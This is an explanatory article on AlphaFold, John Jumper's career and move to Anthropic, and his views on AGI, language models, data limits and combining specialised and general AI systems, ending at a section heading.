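# John Jumper on the future capabilities of AI and general-purpose systems

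## Who John Jumper is and what AlphaFold does

John Jumper is an American scientist who led the team behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's family of AI systems for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jumper has spoken publicly both about AlphaFold, which does one job extremely well, and about the general-purpose systems that much of the AI industry is trying to build, which are meant to do almost any job.

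### Proteins and the price of a structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Living things use twenty standard kinds. Once a cell has built the chain, the chain folds within seconds into a tangled shape with coils, pockets and sometimes long loose tails. Proteins carry out most of the processes in a cell, and a protein's shape largely determines which other molecules it can stick to. Biologists therefore want to see a protein's structure when they are trying to learn what it does or how a drug might block it.

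In principle, a computer could work out a protein's structure. Jamie Durrani's 2024 feature in Chemistry World traces the idea to the American chemist Christian Anfinsen, who unfolded a protein in the mid-20th century, let it fold again, and found that it always returned to its original form. Anfinsen concluded that the order of the amino acids determines the shape. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal then pointed out how hard the calculation would be. Even a fairly short chain has so many possible configurations that trying them all would take eons at a rate of trillions per second.

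So biologists measured structures in the laboratory instead, often by X-ray crystallography. They get many copies of a protein to form a regular crystal, then work out the positions of the atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Growing the crystals can be very slow. In a lecture to young scientists at Lindau in Germany, Jumper recalled a paper in which researchers waited a year for crystals to appear (Mihai, 2025, *Folding Into Greatness*).

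In *AlphaFold* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Jumper estimates that determining one protein structure takes about a year and costs about $100,000. These are rough figures, and he also mentions doctoral theses that made progress towards a single structure without determining it. By 2020 laboratories had determined somewhere between 180,000 and 200,000 structures, covering a tiny fraction of the proteins in nature. By Jumper's estimate, that work would have cost roughly $20 billion.

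### What AlphaFold 2 achieved

Researchers had claimed for decades that they could predict protein structures, often based on proteins whose structures they already knew. In 1994 the computational biologists John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis set up a blind test of these claims, called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), which runs every two years. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, hand out only the amino acid sequences, and compare each team's predictions with the measured structures.

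The usual score is the global distance test, or GDT. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one, finds the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position, and averages the four. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom. For many years the winners scored 30 to 40. The first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, which Moult told Durrani was a surprise "but not one that blew your socks off", since other groups were close behind.

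AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020 and averaged around 90 on difficult targets. Its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and the organisers declared the problem "largely solved for single proteins".

Many proteins work as parts of larger assemblies or switch between several shapes, and Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) reports that researchers still struggle to predict those changing states. Jumper notes that AlphaFold is not sensitive to changes in a single amino acid, the kind of change behind many inherited diseases. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extends the method to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. He described its results for these molecules as "more hit and miss", mainly because there is far less data to train on.

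DeepMind also released AlphaFold 2's predictions for free in a public database. The database opened in 2021 with about 350,000 predicted structures, including one for every protein in the human body. A year later, DeepMind added about 200 million more, covering almost every protein known to science. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s killer app*, puts the current total above 240 million, though most people still quote 200 million.

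AlphaFold's predictions vary in quality, so it gives each part of a structure a confidence score to show biologists which regions to trust. About 36% of its predictions for human proteins are high-confidence, compared with about 73% for the bacterium E. coli. Part of that gap probably arises because human proteins contain more stretches with no fixed shape, which laboratory methods also handle poorly.

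### Specialised and general-purpose systems

AlphaFold is a specialised system, meaning that its makers built and trained it for a single kind of problem. Jumper also uses the word "narrow". AlphaFold 2 takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a structure. It cannot accept a request to summarise a paper as input.

A general-purpose system is meant to handle many kinds of task. The main examples today are large language models (LLMs), the technology inside ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. As Kahn explains, AlphaFold 2 also uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind these chatbots, but DeepMind trained it on protein sequences and known structures rather than text.

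Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. There is no agreed test for it, and people who disagree about when it will arrive may mean different things by it. AGI was DeepMind's ultimate goal from its founding in 2010, years before it began working on proteins. The protein project grew partly out of a company hackathon, where a few researchers looked for "grand challenges in biology" and spent a week trying to train an AI agent to play Foldit, a video game about folding proteins. Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since university.

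### A worked example: which sperm protein binds to the egg?

On the Google DeepMind podcast, Jumper gave an example of what a specialised system can do for a working biologist. Researchers studying fertilisation wanted to know which proteins make a sperm stick to an egg. They understood the proteins on the egg's side well, but had about 2,000 candidates on the sperm's side, all known to be on the cell's surface, and no strong reason to prefer one over another.

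Nobody would fund measuring a structure for every candidate to answer one question about fertilisation. At a year and $100,000 each, the 2,000 measurements would take 2,000 years of laboratory work and cost $200 million. A hundred laboratories working in parallel would finish in twenty years for the same money.

With AlphaFold, the researchers could try all 2,000 candidates. Jumper says a prediction generally takes five minutes, so at one prediction per candidate, a single machine would finish in about seven days. The real search may well have taken longer, because predicting proteins together takes more computing than predicting one alone, and the researchers might have needed to test each candidate against more than one egg protein. Even at an hour per prediction, one machine would finish in twelve weeks.

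The comparison somewhat overstates AlphaFold's advantage. The $100,000 is the cost of measuring a structure, and biologists have cheaper ways to test whether two proteins stick together. Those tests can miss brief or weak contacts, which is a real problem in fertilisation, but a laboratory without AlphaFold would have started with them, or with a shorter list of proteins.

According to Jumper, two independent groups ran the search and both found the same protein, whose function had been unknown. When they removed or altered it in the laboratory, sperm and egg still came close to each other, but fertilisation failed. The biological conclusion is based on that experiment, because a predicted fit between two molecules is a reason to test them but could be wrong.

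Jumper could not recall the protein's full name on the podcast. It appears to be TMEM81, which also features in a 2024 paper, *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse*. The researchers used a different method from the one Jumper described. They noticed that TMEM81 resembles two sperm proteins involved in fertilisation, IZUMO1 and SPACA6, and then used AlphaFold to look for pairings within a small set of proteins that biologists already considered important. AlphaFold predicted a cluster of five proteins, three from the sperm and two from the egg. The paper supports the idea that TMEM81 belongs where sperm and egg meet, but the figure of 2,000 candidates and the description of the follow-up experiment come from Jumper's account.

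People chose the question, drew up the list, and designed the experiment that answered it. AlphaFold supplied the step between the list and the experiment. This was also an unusually favourable case. Jumper guessed on the same podcast that AlphaFold had made structural biology as a whole, the study of the shapes of molecules in cells, "maybe" 10% faster.

### From physics to DeepMind

Jumper came to biology by accident. He was born in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1985 and earned a degree in physics and mathematics from Vanderbilt University in 2007. He then began a doctorate in theoretical physics at Cambridge but left with a master's degree. He applied for jobs in finance, and the hedge fund D. E. Shaw passed his application to its research affiliate, where he spent three years simulating the movement of proteins on custom-built computers. In 2011 he started a doctorate in theoretical chemistry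 at the University of Chicago. Without the custom hardware, he turned to machine learning to make up for the missing computing power. He finished in 2017 and joined DeepMind late that year. Jumper says Hassabis let him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his doctorate; Durrani puts the appointment a little later, shortly after the 2018 round of CASP. On 9 October 2024, Jumper and Hassabis were jointly awarded half of the Nobel Prize, and the other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins.

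### The move to Anthropic

On 19 June 2026, Jumper wrote on X that he had decided to leave Google DeepMind "after nearly nine years" and join Anthropic. Singh (2026) reported the news for Reuters the same day in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Anthropic did not immediately answer the agency's questions about his new role. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, Jumper called DeepMind a "special place" in his post and planned to take time to recharge before starting.

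By then Jumper may no longer have been working mainly on proteins. Bloomberg reported that he had been a key member of the team developing Google's AI coding tools, and that former employees said Google had struggled to sell such tools to businesses. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, repeated this account. If Bloomberg is right, Jumper had recent first-hand experience with general-purpose AI, which is relevant to his comments about language models.

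Jumper gave no reason for leaving. 听雨 (2026) notes this in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and describes his post about leaving as thanks from beginning to end. Other people have suggested reasons. Anthropic was strong in coding, where DeepMind staff worried about falling behind, and had been investing in biology. In April 2026 it bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in shares. An analyst quoted by Reuters suggested that companies like Anthropic attract researchers with less bureaucracy and a tighter focus on "superintelligence", AI well beyond human ability. Any of these might have influenced Jumper, but the move does not show what he believes about AGI.

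His departure was also one of many. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the AlphaFold researchers Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed him to Anthropic. Nolan also reports that Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind has dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team, although a spokesperson told Scientific American that many of its members had moved to other work more than a year earlier. The AlphaFold database and prediction server remain open to the public.

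### His main public statements

Jumper made all the following statements while he still worked for Google DeepMind. The talks and podcasts are available mostly as machine-made transcripts, so their exact wording is less certain than that of the printed interviews.

- **2024:** remarks in the business magazine Forbes.
- **2024:** a symposium for that year's Nobel laureates at the Swedish embassy in Washington, covered in Chemistry World's *AlphaFold developer says AI is just getting started in science*.
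- **2025:** a talk for Y Combinator, the Californian start-up investor.
- **2025:** an interview with MIT Technology Review.
- **28 November 2025:** the Google DeepMind podcast, with the presenter Hannah Fry.
- **28 November 2025:** an interview with Fortune for the fifth anniversary of AlphaFold 2.
- **June 2026:** the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, recorded before he announced the move.

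## What Jumper says about AGI, language models and timelines

Jumper gave his most direct public answer about AGI on the Google DeepMind podcast of 28 November 2025. The presenter, Hannah Fry, played him a clip from an interview he gave in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In it, he called the techniques of the time powerful but "still far short of a real artificial intelligence", meaning one that could think and make decisions. Fry asked whether he had changed his mind.

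Without answering yes or no, Jumper replied that these machines are extraordinarily useful for solving problems whether or not they can think, and that their distance from AGI is "almost beside the point". He added that he wouldn't necessarily use the word "think" for AlphaFold. He believes the industry's work may or may not lead to AGI, but "we will certainly end up with useful systems".

### The case for useful systems first

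Jumper begins his argument with chess, which researchers once treated as a test of intelligence. They expected that a machine able to play it well would more or less be intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Jumper misdates the match to 1994). But Deep Blue could only play chess, and Jumper points out that chess programs did not lead to machines that can read and write. He is wary of newer tests for the same reason, and thinks Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, has a rather optimistic name.

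Chess turned out not to need general intelligence, and some valuable scientific problems may not need it either. Jumper wants to find the ones that are "so easy in a certain sense" that machines can do superbly on them before anyone builds AGI. Predicting protein structure was one, since researchers already had measured structures to train on and CASP to show whether a method worked. Jumper also says in Science Friday's radio interview *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025) that his team trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 chips and AlphaFold 3 on about 256, far fewer than a large language model needs.

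Jumper therefore thinks researchers should look for more problems like this, borrowing techniques from the people trying to build AGI without getting "tied up in the philosophy". They should judge the result by asking whether they can measure its reliability and whether it is reliable enough for a particular job.

Jumper thinks it is "kind of a weird demand" to want to understand an AI system perfectly before using it. Scientists have long managed without perfect understanding. Early crystallographers couldn't be sure that a protein had the same shape in a crystal as in liquid, though later experiments showed that it mostly did. Aircraft engineers know the equations for airflow but still build wind tunnels. Biologists using AlphaFold rely on its confidence scores, which have proved a good guide to which predictions are right. Jumper would like more research into how AlphaFold works internally,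 mainly because it could help people build a better version.

This argument is strong for tools like AlphaFold but less convincing for language models. Deep Blue showed that passing one hard test is poor evidence of general ability. But a language model can already write software, translate text and summarise papers, so its abilities are much broader than a chess program's.

Reliability is also easiest to measure when there is a known answer to compare with. Even within the AlphaFold family, errors have become harder to spot. Jumper says AlphaFold 2's wrong answers often "look stupid", while AlphaFold 3's are sometimes plausible. His impression, which isn't based on a survey, is that this hasn't led to more bad conclusions, because biologists check the confidence scores and test predictions in the laboratory. It would be much harder to produce a trustworthy confidence score for a language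 model's plan for a five-year research programme.

### Predict, control, understand

Jumper explains what he means by "understanding" in Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left*, published on 22 June 2026. The recording is probably much older, because he describes AlphaFold 3, which came out in May 2024, as about a year old.

He distinguishes three abilities:

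- **Predict:** say in advance what a measurement will show.
- **Control:** make the measurement come out at a value you have chosen. His example is 17.
- **Understand:** predict from a small set of facts that one person can pass on to another. The facts should fit on an index card.

AlphaFold makes predictions, and it can help people control things, for instance when they design a drug to change how a protein behaves. But Jumper says that, at least for now, people still "have to derive" their own understanding.

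One of his examples shows the difference. Researchers were studying how cells dispose of hundreds of proteins they no longer need. Genetic experiments pointed to midnolin, a human protein that almost nobody had studied. When the researchers reduced the amount of midnolin, cells stopped recycling those proteins, but nobody knew how midnolin recognised them.

The researchers ran AlphaFold on midnolin together with about 500 of these proteins. In roughly 40% of cases, it predicted the same pattern, with a piece of the other protein clamped between two parts of midnolin. In the laboratory, the researchers then removed the clamped piece from about ten of the proteins. As expected, the cell stopped destroying nine of them. The tenth was only partly protected, and when the researchers rechecked the AlphaFold predictions, they found two places where midnolin might grip it. When they removed the second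 piece as well, the cell stopped destroying that protein too.

AlphaFold supplied the 500 predictions. The understanding is the one-sentence rule that people drew from them: midnolin recognises a protein by clamping onto a short piece of it. The rule also gave the researchers some control, since they could now save a protein by removing that piece.

Jumper's definition requires a person to do the understanding, so no machine could meet it alone. But a language model might read the 500 predictions, notice the clamp and explain it in a sentence, which is most of the work that Jumper assigns to people. He was talking about AlphaFold, and his qualifier "at this moment" allows that other systems may do more.

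### How language models learn and what they lack

On the same podcast, the presenter, Tim Scarfe, asked Jumper about AGI and intelligence in general. Jumper warned against what he considers the most seductive idea in machine learning, which is to decide that intelligence needs some ingredient, such as the ability to form concepts, and then build a component into the program to provide it. He thinks it is reasonable to test such ideas, but much of what people thought they would have to build in has emerged from training.

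For example, neighbouring amino acids in a protein are joined by a bond about 1.3 ångströms long. Jumper's team never gave AlphaFold this length, because they knew it would be obvious from the data.

He thinks language models acquire concepts in a similar way. Their basic training is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and Jumper argues that it is hard to choose the next word well without some sense of where the sentence is going. He therefore disagrees with people who conclude from this training that a model can have no idea what is coming two or three words later. In his account, a model develops general concepts only because training pushes it to predict text "really, really well".

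This kind of learning is expensive. Jumper says progress tends to be "log linear", meaning that performance improves by equal steps as effort multiplies:

performance ≈ a + b × log(effort)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the task and the method. If ten times the effort adds five points to a model's score on a test, adding fifteen points would take a thousand times the effort. Jumper says researchers don't yet have a good answer for how to get the same concepts with less effort.

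Progress can still be fast under this formula, because companies have increased their spending very quickly and better methods can change the constants. Jumper says chat models have become "vastly better in the last three, four years", and he credits the details of researchers' daily work more than the transformer design that the models share.

He also thinks language models lack good memory of their own. A model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Developers work around this with a "harness", ordinary software around the model. The harness can let the model write notes and read them later, or repeat its goal to it during a long task. Jumper said nobody had worked out how to train those abilities into the network so that the model would remember just as well without the harness.

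Developers did have partial methods, such as context distillation, in which they train a model to give the same answers without a set of instructions as it gave with them. This moves particular information into the weights. Jumper wanted something more ambitious, a network with a much better memory in general. His remark probably dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what the leading companies can do at the end of 2026.

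### His forecasts

Jumper doesn't give a date for AGI in any of these interviews, or a probability that it will arrive by a certain year. His forecasts are almost all about biology and scientific tools, and few have dates.

| When and where | What he expects | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Chemistry World | AlphaFold will look like one of the first of many AI systems that mattered to biology (he calls this a hope) | "In time" |
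| 18 November 2025, Science Friday | Language models will be "a really big deal" for science | No date |
| 18 November 2025, Science Friday | Combining language models with specialised systems will be transformative, if researchers can make it work | "In a few years" |
| 28 November 2025, Google DeepMind | We will know how much harder it is to design proteins than to predict their structures | Three years, so late 2028 |
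| 28 November 2025, Google DeepMind | People will no longer talk about protein design as incredibly difficult | Within 15 years, so by 2040 |
| 28 November 2025, Google DeepMind | AI tools will rule out more hypotheses in advance, making experiments better | No date |

Jumper's 15-year forecast was an outer limit, and he also said that protein design was advancing rapidly. Researchers had already become very good at designing proteins that stick where they want them to. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are harder to design because a useful one has to work fast, survive many rounds of the reaction and avoid causing other reactions.

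Jumper compares the problem to building a bicycle. Anyone can recognise one by its two wheels, handlebars and chain, but putting those parts together doesn't guarantee a bicycle that works. He gave only a loose timeline when Fry asked how much harder design was than prediction, telling her to ask him again in three years.

He also expects some questions to remain very hard, including the origin of life and the deep history of evolution. Scientists have the DNA of species alive today and of some from the fairly recent past. For anything much older, they have to reason from indirect evidence, and an AI system would have no direct data to learn from.

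In these interviews, Jumper is enthusiastic but measured about language models. On Science Friday in November 2025, he called them "shockingly effective at scientific discourse" and said they were starting to reason scientifically, but weren't as good as a human specialist in the specialist's own field. The models have improved a great deal since then.

Jumper's only known public statement since early June 2026 is his post about leaving for Anthropic. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives a fairly full summary of the post in *诺奖得主出走* (2026), which includes nothing about AGI, language models or timelines. Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind* (2026) appeared on 9 October, but it covers the move he had announced in June.

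### Does it matter when AGI arrives?

For a biologist choosing a tool this year, Jumper is right that the distance to AGI hardly matters, but it matters much more to people making long-term plans. A foundation, for example, might be deciding whether to fund a ten-year project to build specialised software for designing enzymes. If general-purpose systems will be able to do the job in three years, the foundation would do better to spend the money on laboratories, because someone will still have to test the designs. If such systems are thirty years away, the project looks much more sensible.

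Jumper's own forecast of fifteen years could also be far too cautious if AI systems can soon carry out most biological research themselves.

AGI also matters for safety, and a reliability score measures only part of the risk. AlphaFold produces a structure and a scientist decides what to do with it, but a general-purpose system may run code, send messages and make purchases on its own. It could do harm in a situation nobody had tested, or carry out a harmful request very reliably. Governments and companies need time to prepare for such systems, so they need at least a rough idea of when to expect them.

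Jumper could reply that they don't need the term AGI to do this. They could ask when a system will be able to run a company's software unaided, or help someone make a biological weapon, and test for each ability separately. That would fit his preference for measuring what a system can do, and it would avoid an argument about the definition of AGI. But people would still have to forecast when those abilities will arrive, which is the question he sets aside.

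Jumper doesn't discuss the risks of AGI in any of these interviews, though he may have done so elsewhere. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, stressed the urgent need for safety research in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview recorded just after he heard about the award. He hoped the prize would make people take his fears more seriously. Jumper told Fry that he might use his prize to influence how the public thinks about and funds science. He also joked that people expect a Nobel laureate's opinion on any subject to be "a bit valid even if it's not".

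Jumper's silence on AGI risk may come from caution about speaking outside his field. When Science Friday asked whether people would have to compete with AI for electricity, he said large language models were "not really my area of expertise" and talked instead about the energy AlphaFold uses.

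## How specialised systems and language models fit together

Jumper ended a Y Combinator talk to start-up founders in June 2025 by asking how general AI for science will be, which he called the most exciting question in the field. AI might transform a few narrow parts of science, as AlphaFold did with protein structures, or researchers might build very broad systems. He expects researchers to build the broad systems, according to the transcript in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*.

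Jumper built a specialised system and often defends that way of working, but mostly for problems where data is scarce. He thinks scientists who have few measurements have to make up for it with ideas about the problem.

He also thinks a narrow system can become broader. DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict one protein at a time. Two days after the code came out, the researcher Yoshitaka Moriwaki showed that joining two proteins with a stretch of filler let AlphaFold predict how they fit together. On the Google DeepMind podcast, Jumper said this trick beat every existing method while his own team was still building a proper version. He thinks a model has to learn "a lot of deep facts" to become very good at one task, and people can then find other uses for those facts.

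### What the ideas in AlphaFold 2 were worth

Jumper told the founders that machine learning depends on data, computing power and research, and that people talk too little about the research. He says on Machine Learning Street Talk that the first AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 learned from the same data, so extra data can't explain AlphaFold 2's improvement. He also says that replacing the older type of network with a standard transformer left accuracy about the same, so the transformer alone can't explain it either.

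Jumper uses an experiment from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory to quantify the contribution of the research. By his account, AlphaFold 2 matched the first AlphaFold with only 1% of the data, so the new ideas helped as much as a hundredfold increase in data.

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, describe the experiment. DeepMind hadn't released the code for training AlphaFold 2, so they wrote their own version and trained it on smaller and smaller random samples of the known structures. They scored the results with the local distance difference test, or lDDT. This takes pairs of amino acids that are close together in the measured structure, within 15 ångströms, and checks how well the prediction reproduces the distances between them:

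lDDT = (P₀.₅ + P₁ + P₂ + P₄) / 4

Each P is the fraction of distances that are right to within that many ångströms, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| System | Protein chains in training | Share of full set | lDDT | Test proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold | about 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 | CAMEO |
| OpenFold | 10,000 | 7.6% | above 0.81 | CAMEO |
| OpenFold | 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 | CAMEO |
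| First AlphaFold | over 100,000 | – | 0.62 | CASP13 |

The OpenFold scores come from short training runs. A fully trained version scores about 0.90. CAMEO is an online service that tests prediction methods on newly measured structures.

These figures support Jumper's claim, but the comparison is less exact than he suggests. The two systems faced different test proteins, so a gap of 0.02 means little. The 1% also counts only measured structures. Both systems also had evolutionary data: sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so these sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. The model trained on 1,000 structures still had those clues for every protein it was given. Ahdritz and colleagues warn that nobody has shown the design would do as well on problems without such clues.

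The experiment also doesn't show that the first AlphaFold would have matched AlphaFold 2 with a hundred times more data. Its accuracy might have levelled off well below AlphaFold 2's.

The variety of proteins in the training set also mattered. When Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole families of protein shapes, accuracy fell faster than when they removed proteins at random. A model trained on 6,400 proteins from a tenth of the families did worse than one trained on 5,000 proteins chosen at random.

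### Many medium-sized ideas

Jumper's team also measured how much individual ideas contributed by running ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much accuracy it loses. They measured accuracy in GDT, the 0-to-100 score used at CASP. AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 points higher on it than the first AlphaFold.

AlphaFold 2 lost only two or three points when Jumper's team removed the component responsible for equivariance, even though many researchers credited equivariance for AlphaFold 2's success. Equivariance is a way of building the geometry of space into a network. If you rotate the protein, the prediction rotates with it, and the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, a 2022 review, argues that this let the network focus on folding.

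Removing almost any other part on its own also reduced performance only slightly. Jumper thinks the largest drop, about 12 to 15 points, came from removing that component together with recycling, which feeds the network's output back in for further refinement. Even then, AlphaFold 2 was well ahead of its predecessor. Jumper explains that his team had solved many of the problems in two ways, so the system could lose one solution without much harm. Removing parts one at a time therefore makes each look less important than it is.

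Jumper suspects that a less famous idea mattered more than equivariance. During training, the team took each amino acid in turn and measured the errors in where the network placed all the others relative to it. This rewarded the network for getting each neighbourhood right, even if it had put two distant parts of the protein at the wrong angle to each other. He compares the whole system to winning a baseball game with 18 doubles rather than one or two home runs.

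### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Programmers spent years encoding what grandmasters knew into chess programs, which then lost to programs that searched far more moves. General methods also overtook those built on human knowledge in speech recognition and computer vision.

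Jumper says he doesn't love the lesson "as people try and apply it", and calls AlphaFold 2 the opposite of it. But the evidence above doesn't refute Sutton, who accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term but predicts that it will hold researchers back as computing power grows. A specialised design that outperforms a simpler one when both are trained on 1,000 structures could still do worse when both are trained on 100 million.

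Some of Jumper's own stories fit Sutton's view. His team once deleted a set of layers borrowed from image recognition without replacing them, and the model got better. They also found it helped to ignore that a protein is a connected chain. AlphaFold 2 starts with all the amino acids piled on top of each other and moves them as if they were loose, because twisting a chain with hundreds of joints into shape takes many more steps.

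AlphaFold 3 went further in this direction. AlphaFold 2's network received evolutionary data at almost every stage, but many of the molecules the team now wanted to add, such as drugs, have no evolutionary history. The researchers examined the network's middle layers and found that it used this data mainly at the start and mostly worked on geometry after that. So they kept the evolutionary data for a few early layers and used a simpler module for the rest. They also dropped the equivariant component because the ablations had shown that it contributed little.

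They also replaced the final stage, which was designed around a protein's backbone, with diffusion, a method best known from image generators. In training, the network receives a blurred structure and learns to restore the correct one. The same method works for DNA, RNA and drugs, though it also makes the system more likely to predict structure that isn't there. Accuracy improved a great deal, even for pairs of proteins, which AlphaFold 2 could already handle.

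Jumper disagreed when Fry suggested that this had massively simplified the model. AlphaFold 3 still contains a lot of design specific to molecules, and his team knew what to remove because they had spent years studying the problem. But they improved the system partly by removing their own ideas, which they did to make it broader.

*Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) notes that Apple's SimpleFold predicts protein structures with a simpler design than AlphaFold's and without looking up related sequences. However, SimpleFold learned largely from structures predicted by earlier specialised AI systems, which supplied the large amount of data that a general method needs.

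### Jumper's reply: data runs out

Jumper responds to the bitter lesson by arguing that data is finite. Laboratories add about 12,000 protein structures a year to a collection of some 200,000, so the collection would take almost 17 years to double at that rate. Researchers who want a better system sooner have to get more out of the existing data. He says the same now applies to language models, because the internet is finite too. He does take one lesson from Sutton, that researchers should have "some humility" about what they build in and what they leave to the data.

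There is good evidence that research matters for language models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than most outsiders had estimated.

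oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well after their first stage of training, with a loss (a measure of prediction error) of about 0.904. Yet GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of general capability, while o1 scores 142.5. The difference comes from what happened afterwards, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours the ones that succeed.

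This is a strong argument against the view that progress comes only from bigger models, but a weaker one against Sutton. Reinforcement learning is a general method that uses a lot of computing power, and researchers can apply it without building in facts about chemistry or grammar. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Jumper gave the founders one reason for its importance when he said that most of the computing behind AlphaFold 2 went into ideas that didn't work. He reckons that a very successful machine-learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten.

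Jumper is right that research can substitute for data, but the research that has helped language models most differs from the kind that made AlphaFold 2 special. This makes it more likely that he is also right about broad systems.

### What fusion would involve

Jumper proposes combining the knowledge in specialised scientific systems with that in language models, an approach he calls fusion. The simple way is to let a language model use AlphaFold as a tool.

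One of his examples from biology shows how that might go. Researchers at MIT wanted to deliver treatments using a natural "molecular syringe", a protein machine that attaches to a cell and injects another protein into it. They needed it to attach to different cells, and had tried over a hundred ways of changing it. Then they used AlphaFold to predict its structure. The prediction wasn't especially good, but they saw legs at the bottom and realised these must be what grips the cell. They replaced the legs with a designed protein, and the syringe delivered its cargo to the cells they had chosen in a mouse's brain.

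With a language model in charge, the same work would go roughly like this:

1. A researcher asks the model how to make the syringe attach to another type of cell.
2. The model writes a request containing the amino acid sequence, and ordinary software passes it to AlphaFold.
3. AlphaFold returns a file with the position of every atom and a confidence score for each part.
4. The model reads the file and suggests a change.

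Steps 2 and 3 are easy. Jumper doubts step 4, because he isn't sure a language model can understand three-dimensional coordinates as well as a person can. A typical protein has a couple of thousand atoms, so the file contains at least 6,000 numbers, including the coordinates of the legs. A current model could write a program to measure distances, or draw the structure and look at the picture. That would help, but the model would still have to recognise that the legs were interesting.

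The file also contains only AlphaFold's answer. It leaves out most of what the network learned about proteins to produce it, such as the knowledge Moriwaki drew on with his filler trick.

Jumper therefore wants a deeper integration, with one model that would match AlphaFold on proteins and also draw on the entire biology literature. It would have to connect a paper's description of a protein's function to the part of the structure that performs it, and do the same for DNA sequences. He hasn't described a design, but he said he was "kind of hopeful" and that people would have to build it.

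### General models in mathematics

The best evidence so far that general systems can replace specialised ones comes from mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. Together, the systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal.

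A year later, the company used a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model. Gemini read the problems in English, wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit, and solved five of the six, enough for a gold-medal score. It still had specialised knowledge, which Google DeepMind had added to the general model through extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions.

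By late 2026, Google's systems had moved on to research. On 25 November, the company posted six papers on number theory, game theory and graph theory by Cogentic, a team of AI agents that run on Gemini 4. According to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026), the agents started from the bare problem statements and no human mathematician took part.

A bigger result came a week later. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made a set of predictions about class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every whole number splits into primes in only one way. One prediction is that, for a family of number systems called imaginary quadratic fields, the part of the class group linked to a given prime has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved this for the prime 3 in 1971, but for 5 they couldn't even show that the average had an upper limit.

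Google DeepMind reported in a 191-page paper that Gemini 4 agents had proved the case of 5. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator, and that Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, which verified them.

This supports Jumper's expectation of broad systems, and suggests they are arriving sooner than he seemed to anticipate. It also suggests that using a tool can be enough, at least in mathematics. Lean is a specialised program, and the agents simply send it a proof. But Lean's output is much easier to use than AlphaFold's, because Lean either accepts the proof or identifies the step that fails.

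### General models on proteins

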